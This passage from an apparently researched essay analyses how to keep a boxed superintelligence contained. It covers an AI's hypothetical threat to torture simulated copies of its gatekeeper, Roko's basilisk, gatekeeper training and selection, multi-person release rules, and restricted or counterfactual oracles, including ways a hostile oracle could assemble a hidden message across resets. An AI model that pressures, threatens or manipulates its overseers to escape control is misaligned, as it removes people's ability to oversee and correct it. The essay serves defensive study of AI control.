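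For the gatekeeper, this means giving each copy's suffering a weight w relative to their own suffering as the original. Complying looks better when w × N × T > R. Setting w = 1 gives the earlier formula. The threat has no force if w = 0. Adlam's view doesn't make choosing zero irrational, but the choice seems callous, and a gatekeeper who turned out to be a copy would regret it.

A gatekeeper who believes that the AI will torture ten million simulated people has a reason to prevent it out of pity, whether or not the gatekeeper might be one of them. None of the objections to the principle removes that reason.

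### Doubting that the copies exist

So far the gatekeeper has taken the AI's word that it is running the copies. If the AI may be lying, there are two possible worlds, one with copies and one without. The indifference principle applies only within a world, so the gatekeeper can judge the AI's claim on ordinary evidence.

The gatekeeper's chance of being a copy can't be higher than the chance that copies exist, however many the AI says there are. If the gatekeeper is 99% sure that copies exist, the expected harm to them from refusing is at most 0.99 T. There is at least a 1% chance that they are the original, so the expected harm from complying is at least 0.01 R. With R at eight million times T, that is 80,000 T, and the gatekeeper should refuse. They would have to be more than 99.99998% sure that copies exist before the risk to themselves could outweigh the harm from complying.

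Many philosophers would dispute this, because they think the number of copies is evidence. The disagreement is best known from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which researchers toss a fair coin and wake a sleeper once after heads or twice after tails, erasing her memory in between. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues that she should give heads a probability of one third when she wakes, because tails gives her two wakings. If copies count in the same way, a world with ten million copies gets about ten million times the weight, and a gatekeeper who began 99% sure of their existence would comply after all. The paper calls it somewhat unsettling that the indifference principle favours situations with many duplicates of ourselves. Adlam prefers to leave heads at one half, in which case claiming more copies wouldn't make the AI more believable.

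Doubting that the copies exist helps much less when the threat relies on the gatekeeper's pity for them. A gatekeeper who cares about every copy multiplies the number of copies by the chance that they exist, so a large enough number can outweigh a small chance. This is the same problem as Pascal's mugging, and the same defences apply.

### Protective copies and the brain race

Elga was not entirely comfortable with the conclusion that Dr. Evil should surrender, because Dr. Evil could have prepared for the message. He could have installed hundreds of brains in vats, with experiences matching his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. When he read the message, he would conclude that he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth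 could depend on this "brain race".

A referee objected that Dr. Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, and that if he trusts this memory he should also trust that he isn't one of the brains. Elga replied that the memory is good evidence that Dr. Evil installed the brains, but not that whoever has the memory is Dr. Evil.

An institution could protect its gatekeeper in the same way. Suppose it runs M copies of the gatekeeper, each of which suffers a cost T′ if it agrees to release the AI. There are now N + M + 1 people who might be reading the AI's threat, and the indifference principle gives the gatekeeper the same chance of being each one. Refusing costs T in N of these cases. Complying costs R in one case and T′ in M cases. Complying now looks better only when

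N × T > R + M × T′

In the earlier example, N was ten million and R was eight million times T. If T′ equals T, refusing is better when there are more than two million protective copies. If the AI doubles its copies to 20 million, the institution needs more than 12 million, plus one more for each further copy the AI adds.

If every copy refused, the institution would never have to hurt any of them, but it would still have created millions of people and threatened to torture them, just as the AI did. If the gatekeeper gave in anyway, so would the protective copies, and the institution would have to torture them or break its word.

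A reply to Armstrong proposes rewards in place of torture. The gatekeeper vows that once people have a superintelligence they can trust, they will have it use a large share of a galaxy's resources to simulate this conversation over and over. Any copy that refuses to release the AI gets a surprise party and then a blissful life. If the reward is worth B to each copy, releasing the AI looks better only when N × T > R + M × B, which is the earlier formula with B in place of T′.

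Rewarding copies is kinder but probably requires more of them. If a thousand years of torture is 100 times as bad as the reward is good, it takes 100 rewarded copies to offset one threatened copy. Rewarded copies give no protection to someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. The person who proposed the idea accepted this and advised people to give up that view.

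Another reader suggested saving the AI's memory when switching it off. People could later recover the copies from it and give them enough good years to make up for their suffering. This requires no new copies, but someone would have to store a dangerous AI's memory safely for years.

The race also has a loophole on a strict reading of the indifference principle, which compares only situations specified completely, down to every physical constant. Weatherson points out that someone who doesn't know the exact half-life of some new element gives each complete situation a probability of zero, and so satisfies the principle whoever they think they are. Dr. Evil could win the race just by learning that such an element existed. Weatherson takes this as a reason to strengthen the principle before criticising it.

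### Who could afford more copies

Nobody in 2026 can copy a human mind. If the boxed superintelligence is the only system that could, the institution can't make protective copies without its help, even though the institution decides how much hardware the AI gets and can buy more for itself. The reward proposal therefore postpones the copies until people have an AI they trust.

The AI can also threaten to make its copies later, after escaping by some other route, when it would have far more computing power. Each side would then be making promises about resources it doesn't yet have, and the gatekeeper would have to judge which side was more likely to get them.

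Turchin imagines such a contest between superintelligences. Benevolent ones try to rescue people whom evil ones are torturing, by creating so many happier continuations of each victim that the victim should expect to become one of those. Evil AIs can respond by making more suffering copies of the victim. Turchin expects the benevolent side to win, assuming that evil AIs are rare and control far less computing power in total. Even then, an evil AI might succeed if it devoted all its resources to one randomly chosen victim. Winning would also use almost all the resources of the observable universe, which could otherwise go toward creating happier lives from scratch.

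Adding more rewarded copies can't make up for a promise that the gatekeeper doesn't believe. The running example shows this for an AI that always tells the truth and a reward as good as the torture is bad. If the gatekeeper thinks there is at least an even chance that people will keep the promise, enough rewarded copies make refusing better. If the gatekeeper puts the chance at 10%, no number is enough, unless one accepts that a larger number of copies makes it more likely that they exist.

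There is some reason to doubt both promises. By the time people could deliver the reward, the gatekeeper would already have refused, and they would gain nothing by delivering it. The AI would also gain nothing by following through after a refusal. People can bind themselves with laws and budgets, but hardly for a project that needs a share of a galaxy. They would also have to release at least one superintelligence to carry out the project.

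Protective copies have a more practical drawback. To make them, the institution would need a detailed record of the gatekeeper's brain from around the time of the conversation, and the AI probably needs the same record to make its own copies. Scanning the gatekeeper for protection would therefore create the file that makes the threat believable, and an AI that later escaped might obtain it.

### Other replies to the threat

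Many readers doubted that a text terminal could give the AI enough information to copy anybody. A year of conversation at 10,000 words a day comes to about 22 megabytes of text. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing one bit about each would take about 12,500 gigabytes. The AI could guess what all human brains have in common, but not details such as the name of a childhood neighbour the gatekeeper had never mentioned.

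The superintelligence could make up a name and memories, and a simulated person would believe those memories as firmly as anybody believes real ones. But that person wouldn't be a copy of the gatekeeper, because the gatekeeper has different memories, so the indifference principle wouldn't apply. Elga explicitly assumes that Dr. Evil is confident nobody can fabricate memories from scratch. Without that assumption, the gatekeeper faces a worry closer to the ordinary one that their whole life is an illusion, which most people reasonably consider very unlikely.

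The data reply therefore works well against an AI that might be lying, but it fails if the AI always tells the truth and says that the copies are exact. Armstrong also asked readers to consider this case, in which the gatekeeper knows from the AI's design that it is trustworthy.

Another reply is that the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat after a refusal, as is true of most threats. It can't even build a reputation for following through, because nobody outside the box can see whether it did. This is a good reason to expect a bluff, but the reply also fails against a truthful AI, which will do what it said it would.

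A copy can't release the AI, whether or not the AI is truthful, and some readers argued that the copy's decision therefore doesn't matter. But the decision still determines whether the AI tortures the copy, so a selfish copy has a reason to comply. The copy's inability to release the AI supports refusing only when combined with the point that the original will choose the same way.

The most common reply was to switch the AI off at once. The copies' switches do nothing, but if the copies refuse and reach for them, the original does too, and its switch works. If the AI runs its copies in step with the original and at normal human speed, cutting the power ten seconds after the refusal limits each copy's torture to ten seconds. To fit a thousand years into those ten seconds, the AI would have to run every copy about three billion times faster than a human brain. The AI could instead run the copies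 ahead of the real conversation and torture them before the original had answered. Switching it off would then come too late for the copies, but it would still stop the AI from doing anything else.

Another reply is that it isn't worth threatening someone who will predictably refuse, and an AI that can simulate Dave exactly can find out beforehand that he will. This reply is stronger if the AI is truthful, because it then can't bluff and has to spend computing power on the torture whenever a threat fails. A lower chance of refusal is therefore enough to deter it.

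But to find out what Dave would do, the AI may first have to threaten a simulated Dave. If Dave is committed to refusing and hears the threat, he could be that copy. His refusal would then show the AI that threatening the real Dave is pointless, though the copy may suffer for it. A gatekeeper who expects to refuse therefore has some reason to treat hearing the threat as evidence that they are a copy.

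| Reply | Against an AI that may lie | Against an AI that always tells the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Text gives too little data to copy a person | Strong | Fails if the AI says the copies are exact |
| The AI gains nothing by torturing anyone | Strong | Fails |
| A copy's choice releases nothing | True, but no reason for a selfish copy to refuse | The same |
| A predictable refuser isn't worth threatening | Works if the AI can predict the refusal | Works better, because the AI can't bluff |

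The gatekeeper can also ask a truthful AI what it would do after release, and trust the answer. An AI that meant well could say so, and would have no need of a threat. A threat to torture millions of people is strong evidence that releasing the AI would be terrible, which makes R larger.

If the AI really can copy its gatekeeper exactly, the copies may be more useful to it as test subjects than as hostages. It could try different approaches on them to learn how this particular person responds, which it otherwise could not predict accurately. If it still chose to threaten the copies after these tests, the most likely explanation would be that this gatekeeper gives in to that threat.

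### Roko's basilisk

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted a variant in which the AI making the threat doesn't exist yet. Roko suggested that an otherwise benevolent superintelligence might one day punish people, or simulations of them, who had known that it could exist but hadn't worked to create it. If they foresaw the punishment, they might start helping now. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills with its stare, because it supposedly endangers only people who have heard of it.

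Yudkowsky, who co-founded the site, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years, partly because Roko had reported that the idea gave someone nightmares. He didn't think the argument worked, because once such an AI existed, it would gain nothing by punishing people for what they had failed to do. He also argued that the blackmail would require people to know far more about the future AI than they can.

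Armstrong's Dave faces a particular AI making a particular demand. Someone worried about the basilisk has to imagine both the AI and its demand, and can just as easily imagine a future AI that punishes people for helping to build the basilisk. They have no evidence that either is more likely, so neither threat gives them a reason to act. The basilisk also can't threaten anyone who ignores the idea, because it can't send messages before it exists. Turchin knows of nobody who has given in to the threat.

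## Preparing the person

Refusing a threat, ignoring an argument one can't check and switching off the AI all depend on the gatekeeper following through. An institution can try to make this more likely by warning the gatekeeper, training them, choosing them carefully or having them adopt a fixed rule. Psychologists have studied warnings and training for decades, mostly with human persuaders, and in 2026 two teams tested warnings with chatbots as the persuaders.

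### Two kinds of warning

A warning can disclose that people are talking to an AI, or that the AI is trying to persuade them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, but it doesn't require them to disclose what the chatbot is trying to achieve.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared the two warnings in an experiment where 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. With no warning, the chatbot moved people 12.6 points towards its position on a 100-point scale. With a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, the shift was almost the same, at 13.1 points. Another group saw both the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its goal. Their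 views moved by only 6.3 points.

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98% or 99% said so afterwards. The instructions did weaken the chatbot's effect, even though the researchers had presented it to everyone as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. People who saw the instructions reported arguing back more and found the conversation more manipulative. They didn't cut the conversation short, so the weaker effect wasn't due to hearing less.

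Knowing that a message comes from an AI may even make people less guarded. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes experiments in which everyone read the same arguments against their own position, but some believed a person had written them and others an AI. Those who believed it was an AI were more receptive, partly because they assumed that an AI isn't trying to persuade anyone. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026), 3,600 people in Britain and the United States imagined being contacted by a campaign and judged a chatbot less acceptable than a human. However, the experiment didn't measure whether people who disapprove of a chatbot would resist its persuasion in conversation.

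Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could reveal the chatbot's purpose because they had instructed it. Nobody could do the same for a superintelligence that had developed its own goals. But a more general warning may work about as well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models can be prompted to persuade or manipulate people, and may present information selectively. Others were also told which way the model would argue. Across two experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. Telling people the direction as well made no significant difference.

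Neither experiment shows how well a warning protects against a request to act. Orchinik and Rand included a choice between two charities in one experiment, but combined it with four opinion questions. The warnings also left about half the effect in place. This fits the earlier finding that people who could easily tell a chatbot was arguing against them still moved 21 points.

Warnings may help a gatekeeper less than they helped these participants, since anyone guarding a boxed AI presumably already knows it may want to get out. Warnings may do more for people who approve an ordinary assistant's requests all day and have little reason to suspect it. But these people would see the warning constantly, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that its effect may weaken as people get used to it.

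### Inoculation

Inoculation goes further than a warning. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in 1961 by analogy with vaccines. The trainer first warns people that someone will try to influence them, then shows them a weak version of the attack and its refutation. When they later meet the real attack, they should recognise it and have an answer ready.

In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested this with a misleading petition that suggests scientists disagree about whether humans are causing global warming. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of the share of scientists who agree from 84% to 80%. People who first read a message preparing them for this kind of misinformation raised their estimate from 85% to 92%, despite reading the same petition.

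Maertens and colleagues also tested a short video about emotionally manipulative language and an online game in which players spread fake news. Their five experiments had 11,759 participants in total. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Training | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about one false claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Game about six tactics | 0.78 | 0.24, possibly chance | No clear effect |
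| Video about one tactic | 0.30 | Not reported | 0.23 |

The effect sizes aren't directly comparable between rows because each experiment measured something different. But the text lost about half its effect in little more than a week, and the game lost more than two thirds. Most studies wouldn't have detected this decline, since 35 of the 42 combined in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* measured the effect immediately.

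Reminders help if they refresh what people learned. A second video that repeated how to spot manipulative language preserved the whole effect for a month. A video that only repeated the warning about the dangers of misinformation had no detectable effect on people's memory or motivation. In *Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation* (2021), the effect of inoculation lasted at least three months when the researchers tested people regularly, but was no longer detectable after two months when they didn't. An institution that relied on inoculation would therefore have to keep retraining its gatekeepers for as long as it held the AI.

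Training also does less outside the laboratory. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested five videos of about 90 seconds, each on a different manipulative tactic. In the laboratory, the videos improved people's ability to recognise the tactic by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. At the upper end, a typical viewer did better than about 75% of people who hadn't seen the video. The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube and asked one question within a day. Across 22,632 answers, the improvement was just below the minimum they had decided in advance would matter. If half the viewers would have answered correctly anyway, that is four or five more correct answers per 100 people.

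Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that such training made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news. It didn't make them more sceptical overall, so the results don't support the worry that it might just make people distrust everything.

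But those people knew they were supposed to be judging the news, whereas a gatekeeper has to notice manipulation while doing other work. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people the video about emotional language while they scrolled through a simulated feed, and recorded which posts they shared. The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts when the feed consisted entirely of artificial posts written to test that tactic, but not when the researchers mixed in artificial posts that used other tactics or used real posts instead.

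Work on inoculating people against AI persuasion has barely started. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) proposes a theory that people should learn about AI's failures by experiencing them instead of just reading about them, but does not test it. Another approach is to help people during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* (2026) and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) both present interfaces that point out an AI's manipulative tactics to the user. This could mean a gatekeeper doesn't have to remember their training, but the interface still has to recognise the tactic.

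### Training people to refuse a request

Most of this research measures what people believe or recognise. Phishing tests come closer to the gatekeeper's problem, because they measure whether people do something they shouldn't. A phishing email is meant to get its reader to click a link that installs harmful software or steals a password. Many employers send their staff fake ones and show a training page to anyone who clicks.

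In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed a trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The hospital randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training when they clicked, some with interactive exercises and some with advice tailored to the email. The fifth group saw only an error page.

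On average, the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the untrained group. The choice of email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% of recipients clicked on a request to reset their Outlook password, while 31% clicked on a notice about holiday policy, and training made almost no difference to how many clicked on the holiday notice. The hospital also required everyone to take an annual security course, but people who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who were overdue.

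The gain was small partly because few people paid attention to the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. People who completed an interactive session had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't complete it. This could mean that interactive training works, or that careful people are more likely to finish it. When the training was an ordinary web page of advice, the odds of clicking rose with each additional session a person completed.

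Ho and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which trained employees did no better than employees who had only received an email about the consequences of failing another test. The benefit of training may therefore come mainly from the reminder. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study of phishing training at another organisation, also identifies training as a possible source of overconfidence.

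The hospital's results also show that an attacker who keeps trying gets more people to click. About 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. An earlier 15-month study, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), likewise concluded that many employees will eventually fall for a phishing email if the emails keep coming.

Suppose that each attempt on a gatekeeper has a 10% chance of success, and that training reduces this to 9%, roughly the same relative reduction as at the hospital. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds falls from 57% to 53%. Halving the chance per attempt to 5% would lower the chance of at least one success to 34% over eight attempts, but it would be 92% over 50.

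A gatekeeper has several advantages over the hospital employees, who were busy, had to open links as part of their jobs, and had no reason to suspect any one email. A gatekeeper knows who is asking and which action is dangerous. An institution with only a few gatekeepers could also train each of them for weeks and check that they had engaged with the training.

In other ways, the gatekeeper's position is worse. A phishing email can't answer questions or adjust to the reader's doubts, and the hospital sent only one a month, all written by people. A superintelligence could talk to its gatekeeper every day and learn from each refusal. The trial is therefore strong evidence against relying on brief, routine training, but it provides little evidence about how well a few highly motivated people could learn to refuse.

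### Choosing the gatekeeper

If training adds little, an institution might look for people who are already hard to persuade. Orchinik and Rand cite earlier experiments in which people who distrusted AI changed their views less after talking to an AI. It is therefore sensible to look for distrust, although an AI with months to talk could try to earn the gatekeeper's trust before asking for anything.

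It is harder to predict who will benefit from training. Roozenbeek and colleagues checked whether age, education, politics, personality, analytical thinking and other traits affected how well their videos worked, and found that none made a consistent difference.

The institution could instead test candidates directly, but passing a few tests proves little. At the hospital, hundreds of employees who had avoided seven fake emails clicked on the eighth. A candidate who refuses seven times in a row could still give in to as many as a third of attempts. To be 95% confident that a candidate gives in less than once in 100 attempts, the institution would need to see about 300 refusals in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to persuaders like the ones in the tests, and nobody can test a candidate against a superintelligence before one exists.

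### Tactics nobody has seen

Training against manipulation has the same problem. It can prepare a gatekeeper only for tactics that people have already described, and a superintelligence might use a new one.

Training carries over to some extent to arguments it didn't cover. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that inoculated people resisted those arguments too. But Maertens and colleagues point to a later meta-analysis in which training on specific content had larger effects than training on general techniques. And the unfamiliar arguments in this research came from people, so they were probably much closer to the familiar ones than a superintelligence's would be.

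General warnings depend less on knowing the tactic. Orchinik and Rand roughly halved persuasion by warning people that a model can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, with little detail about how. A gatekeeper who is suspicious of the AI's purpose therefore has some protection even against a new method. That protection would fail if they didn't realise anything was influencing them, like the players whom an AI steered by rearranging rewards in a simple game.

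With a fixed rule such as "never release the AI, whatever it says", the gatekeeper doesn't need a list of tactics. As with a refusal policy defined by what the AI asks for, the gatekeeper only has to recognise one act, releasing the AI, and not do it. This is the strongest reply to the worry about unforeseen tactics, because a new tactic doesn't make the forbidden act harder to recognise unless it tricks the gatekeeper about what the act will do.

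A gatekeeper may still break the rule during the conversation. Datawitch entered the AI-box game planning to refuse even after losing the argument, but released the AI anyway. Milgram's obedient participants also acted against their own judgement under pressure from an experimenter. An institution could try to use this kind of pressure itself by having someone with authority sit beside the gatekeeper and insist on refusal.

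Inoculation may not strengthen a personal commitment either. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) tested whether it could protect New Year's resolutions. The messages made people more aware that something might threaten their resolution, but didn't improve their attitude toward the resolution, their confidence or their intention to keep it. The comparison is imperfect, since many resolutions require repeated effort, while a gatekeeper can keep the rule by doing nothing. The experiment also doesn't show how often people keep commitments without help, because it tested a way of strengthening them.

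The hospital trial can't settle the matter, because employees who must open links to do their jobs can't follow a rule against clicking. A better experiment would teach one group to recognise manipulative tactics and just tell another to refuse a particular request. Both groups would lose real money if they gave in to a persuader using tactics the training hadn't covered. If the group with the rule gave in much less often, institutions would have good reason to spend less training time on recognising tactics and more on practising refusal.

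The gatekeeper could practice through drills, in which colleagues regularly ask them to release the AI and check that they refuse. The research on memory suggests that this would help them remember the rule. A gatekeeper who mistakes a real attempt for a drill does no harm by refusing. But drills also let the AI argue that a real attempt is only a drill, so releasing it will have no consequences. The gatekeeper would therefore have to refuse even when certain that a request was only a drill.

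## Changing who can comply, what can be said and what the AI gains

A gatekeeper who can't release the AI doesn't need to practise refusing. Instead of preparing the gatekeeper to resist persuasion, an institution can take away the gatekeeper's power to comply, restrict what the AI can say, or build the AI so that it gains nothing by persuading people.

### Taking the power out of the room

Businesses that hold a lot of cash have dealt with a similar problem for decades, because a cashier facing an armed robber will usually hand over the money. *Target hardening of banks in Australia* (Clarke et al., 1991) suggests that the main benefit of training bank staff may be fewer injuries. A time-lock safe opens only after a fixed wait, so a cashier can't empty it quickly however frightened they are.

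Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, studied shops run by the state betting agency in Victoria. The agency gave staff cash boxes with time locks in late 1980, limited each till drawer to A$500 a year later, and fitted time locks to the main safes in late 1987. Notices at the entrances warned robbers about these measures. Robberies of the shops fell from 40 in 1979 to 14 in 1988, while bank robberies rose from 35 to 61.

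The study had no control group, and business robberies in general also fell sharply in 1988. But most of the decline at the betting shops came earlier. Between 1980 and 1982, robberies there fell from 47 to 16, while bank robberies rose from 44 to 60. Results elsewhere are mixed. Clarke and McGrath report that safes and flat fares almost ended robberies of bus drivers in New York, but that Florida convenience stores with signs about their safes were robbed as often as other stores.

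Pharmacies have had similar success with safes for narcotics. Alberta College of Pharmacy's *Safer pharmacies, safer communities* (2023) describes its rule requiring every pharmacy in the Canadian province to have a time-delay safe by July 2022. Calgary had 89 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 58 in 2022 and three in the first nine months of 2023. The college was judging its own rule, and the police were also taking other measures, but the drop is very large.

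In all three of the 2023 robberies, staff had left the safe open. A detective quoted by the Alberta College of Pharmacy had often seen this, and said that an open safe is just "a cupboard". Even the safes used by the pharmacy chain CVS Health, whose delay cannot be overridden, protect nothing while open. Users of an AI assistant do the equivalent when they get tired of approving each request and grant permanent permission.

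A delay of a few minutes deters robbers because they want to leave before the police arrive, but a boxed AI can wait. Against an AI, a delay helps mainly by giving colleagues time to notice and, if the AI can't keep talking, by letting the effect of a conversation fade. It is safer to give the person who talks to the AI no release command.

Limiting what an operator can do protects only against the acts that the institution has thought of. An operator who can't release the AI may still be able to copy its answer onto a memory stick, build a device from its blueprint or pass a message to someone with more power. The institution would have to search people as they leave, or let them take out only material that others have checked.

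As with Schelling's locked trucks, the AI also needs to know in advance that its gatekeeper is powerless, or it may make a threat when nobody can comply. CBS News asked CVS whether a robber might turn violent instead of waiting, and the company didn't answer directly. The detective in Alberta said most robbers give up and leave.

### Requiring more than one person

If nobody may ever release the AI or grant it anything, the institution can remove the power to do so. Otherwise, it can divide that power so that no one person can use it alone.

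Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of persuading any given person, independent of what the others decide. If 100 people can each release it alone, the chance that they all refuse is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the AI has a 63% chance of getting out. If release requires two people to agree, that chance falls to 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%.

| Who can release the AI | Chance of release |
|---|---|
| Any one of 100 people | 63% |
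| Any two of 100 people | 26% |
| One person | 1% |
| Any two of five people | 0.1% |
| Two named people, who must both agree | 0.01% |

Requiring any two employees to agree is a weak rule in a large organisation, because the AI can try thousands of pairs. The rule's strength depends as much on how many people can take part as on how many must agree.

The low figures also assume that winning over one person has no effect on the others. But someone who has given in can persuade a colleague, who knows and trusts them. Let p be the AI's chance of persuading each person directly, and s the chance that a person who has given in then brings the other one round. With two people who must both agree, the chance of release is

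p² + 2p(1 − p)s

When p is 1% and s is 10%, this comes to about 0.2%, which is 20 times the independent figure. When s is 50%, the formula gives p, so the second person adds no protection. When s is above 50%, two people are worse than one, because the AI has two people to try and usually needs to persuade only one of them.

People's decisions can also be linked even if they have no contact with each other. The 1% might describe the institution's uncertainty about the AI rather than differences between people. If there is a 99% chance that the AI can't persuade anyone and a 1% chance that it can persuade everyone, each person has a 1% chance of giving in. The chance that all 20 members of a committee give in is also 1%, so adding members doesn't reduce the risk.

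An institution can keep s low by making sure the second person never talks to the AI and hears nothing from the first person, and by replacing anyone who starts to argue for release. The second person would decide only from the results of tests the institution had chosen in advance. But if the tests are poor, the second person will approve the release of a dangerous AI without anyone having persuaded them.

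### Security keys and phishing training

Companies have tried both kinds of defence against phishing, which allows a rough comparison. In the hospital trial, training cut clicks by only 1.7 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also cite a study of people who had failed at least five tests in two years. After an intensive course, these people still failed more often than their co-workers. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites research suggesting that training can also make employees tired and mistrustful.

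The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported that Google began requiring employees to log in with physical security keys in early 2017. An employee plugs the key into a computer and presses a button. In the next year and a half, Google had no reported or confirmed takeovers of work accounts among its more than 85,000 employees.

Google's employees used to type in one-time codes from a phone app. An employee can read such a code, so a fake website can ask for it and use it at once on the real site. The security key that replaced these codes uses a different secret for each website and never shows it to the employee. A completely fooled employee can still give away a password, but the thief can't log in without the key.

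The two results measure different things, since the hospital counted clicks and Google counted stolen accounts, which are much rarer. Google also had no control group and was describing its own security. A reader of the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that attackers would switch to other methods, such as malicious software. Even so, unlike training, the key would work as well for the most gullible employee as for the most careful one.

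A security key doesn't stop its owner from misusing it. If an AI persuaded a gatekeeper who held the key to its box, the gatekeeper could use the key to let the AI out. To get the same benefit, the institution would need a lock that requires something other than the gatekeeper's decision, such as signed results from a separate testing team.

### Restricting what the AI can say

If someone must read the AI's answers, the institution can restrict their form. An oracle is an AI that acts only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined ways to control an oracle and found considerable challenges even with this narrow design.

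Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume as a worst case that some message would get the AI released and that the AI knows what that message is. Their low-bandwidth oracle can't send it because it has to choose from a short list of answers people approved beforehand. In the most extreme version, the only answers are yes and no.

A list like this is safe only if no answer on it leads people to do what the AI wants. "Yes" is a dangerous answer to the question "Is it safe to release you?" Asking which of ten candidates should run the laboratory is also risky, since the AI might choose the one most likely to release it later. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where giving an answer helps make it true. For example, if the AI predicts that a share will rise, investors may buy it and push up the price.

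Short answers can also combine into a longer message. Twenty yes-or-no answers, for example, can pick out one message from about a million. Suppose people are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, which is enough to choose among 32 answers. If they need to choose among 1,024, they might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the combined message can be dangerous even if each half is safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking and rewarding each answer before asking the next question, and making the AI care only about the reward for its current answer.

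Resetting the AI after every answer might not stop it from building up a longer message across several answers. Häggström (2018), in *Strategies for an unfriendly oracle AI with reset button*, asks what a hostile AI could do under this arrangement, which the philosopher Toby Ord proposed. The AI couldn't remember its earlier answers, but it might be able to work them out, because it would start from the same state each time and reason in the same way. If a question revealed how many others had come before it, the AI could supply the next piece of the message. Operators could make this harder by leaving such clues out of their questions.

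People who worry about superpersuasion have proposed looser limits for AIs that need to write whole paragraphs. Operators and the AI would exchange only text, with no more than one message every four minutes and an hour's break after every hour. A weaker AI would reword everything the powerful one wrote. It would also reword the operators' questions so that their style revealed less about them. Another proposal would restrict the AI to mathematical proofs, computer code and scientific text.

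Only the limits on length and speed have much experimental support. In the contest with expert debaters, these limits removed the AI's lead but left it about as persuasive as the best humans. An operator who followed the proposed timetable for eight hours a day would still read 60 messages daily, or more than 3,000 words if each message ran to the 54 words the debaters typically wrote.

The case for rewording is theoretical. Rewording should remove effects that depend on exact wording, such as a hidden code or a phrase chosen to upset one particular person. It would leave the facts and reasons, which seem to have accounted for most of the persuasion in the experiments. The weaker AI also has to read the original, so a superintelligence could try to manipulate it instead of the operator. If the weaker AI doesn't understand an answer, its version may be wrong.

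Restricting the AI to formal proofs is better justified, because a computer can check a proof without anyone having to trust the AI or read its explanation. But few questions can be answered with a formal proof. Code is riskier, since a program can do what the operator asked for and something else as well.

Researchers could test these restrictions by training a powerful language model to steer a weaker one that plays the operator, with and without each restriction. This would be cheap and harm nobody. However, the powerful model might succeed by using strange strings of text that confuse only language models, and researchers would then learn little about how to protect people.

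### Designs in which persuasion earns nothing

An AI still has a reason to look for a way around restrictions on the channel. An institution can try to change the AI's incentives with penalties, such as deleting any AI that makes a threat, or in theory with protective copies of the gatekeeper. Some researchers have instead tried to design an AI that would gain nothing from persuading anyone to release it.

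Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A random process occasionally hides the AI's answer from everyone. An automatic system later compares the hidden answer with what happened in the world and rewards the AI according to how accurate it was. Otherwise, the AI receives a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

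Suppose the question is what profit a company will make. The AI answers o, the true profit turns out to be F, and I is 1 if the answer was hidden and 0 if people read it. The reward can be

R = −I × (F − o)²

When people read the answer, I is 0, so the AI gets no reward whether they ignore the answer, believe it or set the AI free. The AI can affect its reward only when the answer stays hidden, and then it does best by giving its honest average estimate of F. People can still use the answers they read, because the AI had to write each one without knowing whether it would be hidden.

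The AI is therefore predicting a world in which nobody has seen its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. They assumed that a published forecast influences customers and investors, so a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if a forecast of 6 is published. The network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its forecasts were hidden, but kept making errors when they were public. The experiment shows that the reward works as intended on a simple forecasting task. It doesn't test whether the design stops manipulation, because the network couldn't manipulate anyone.

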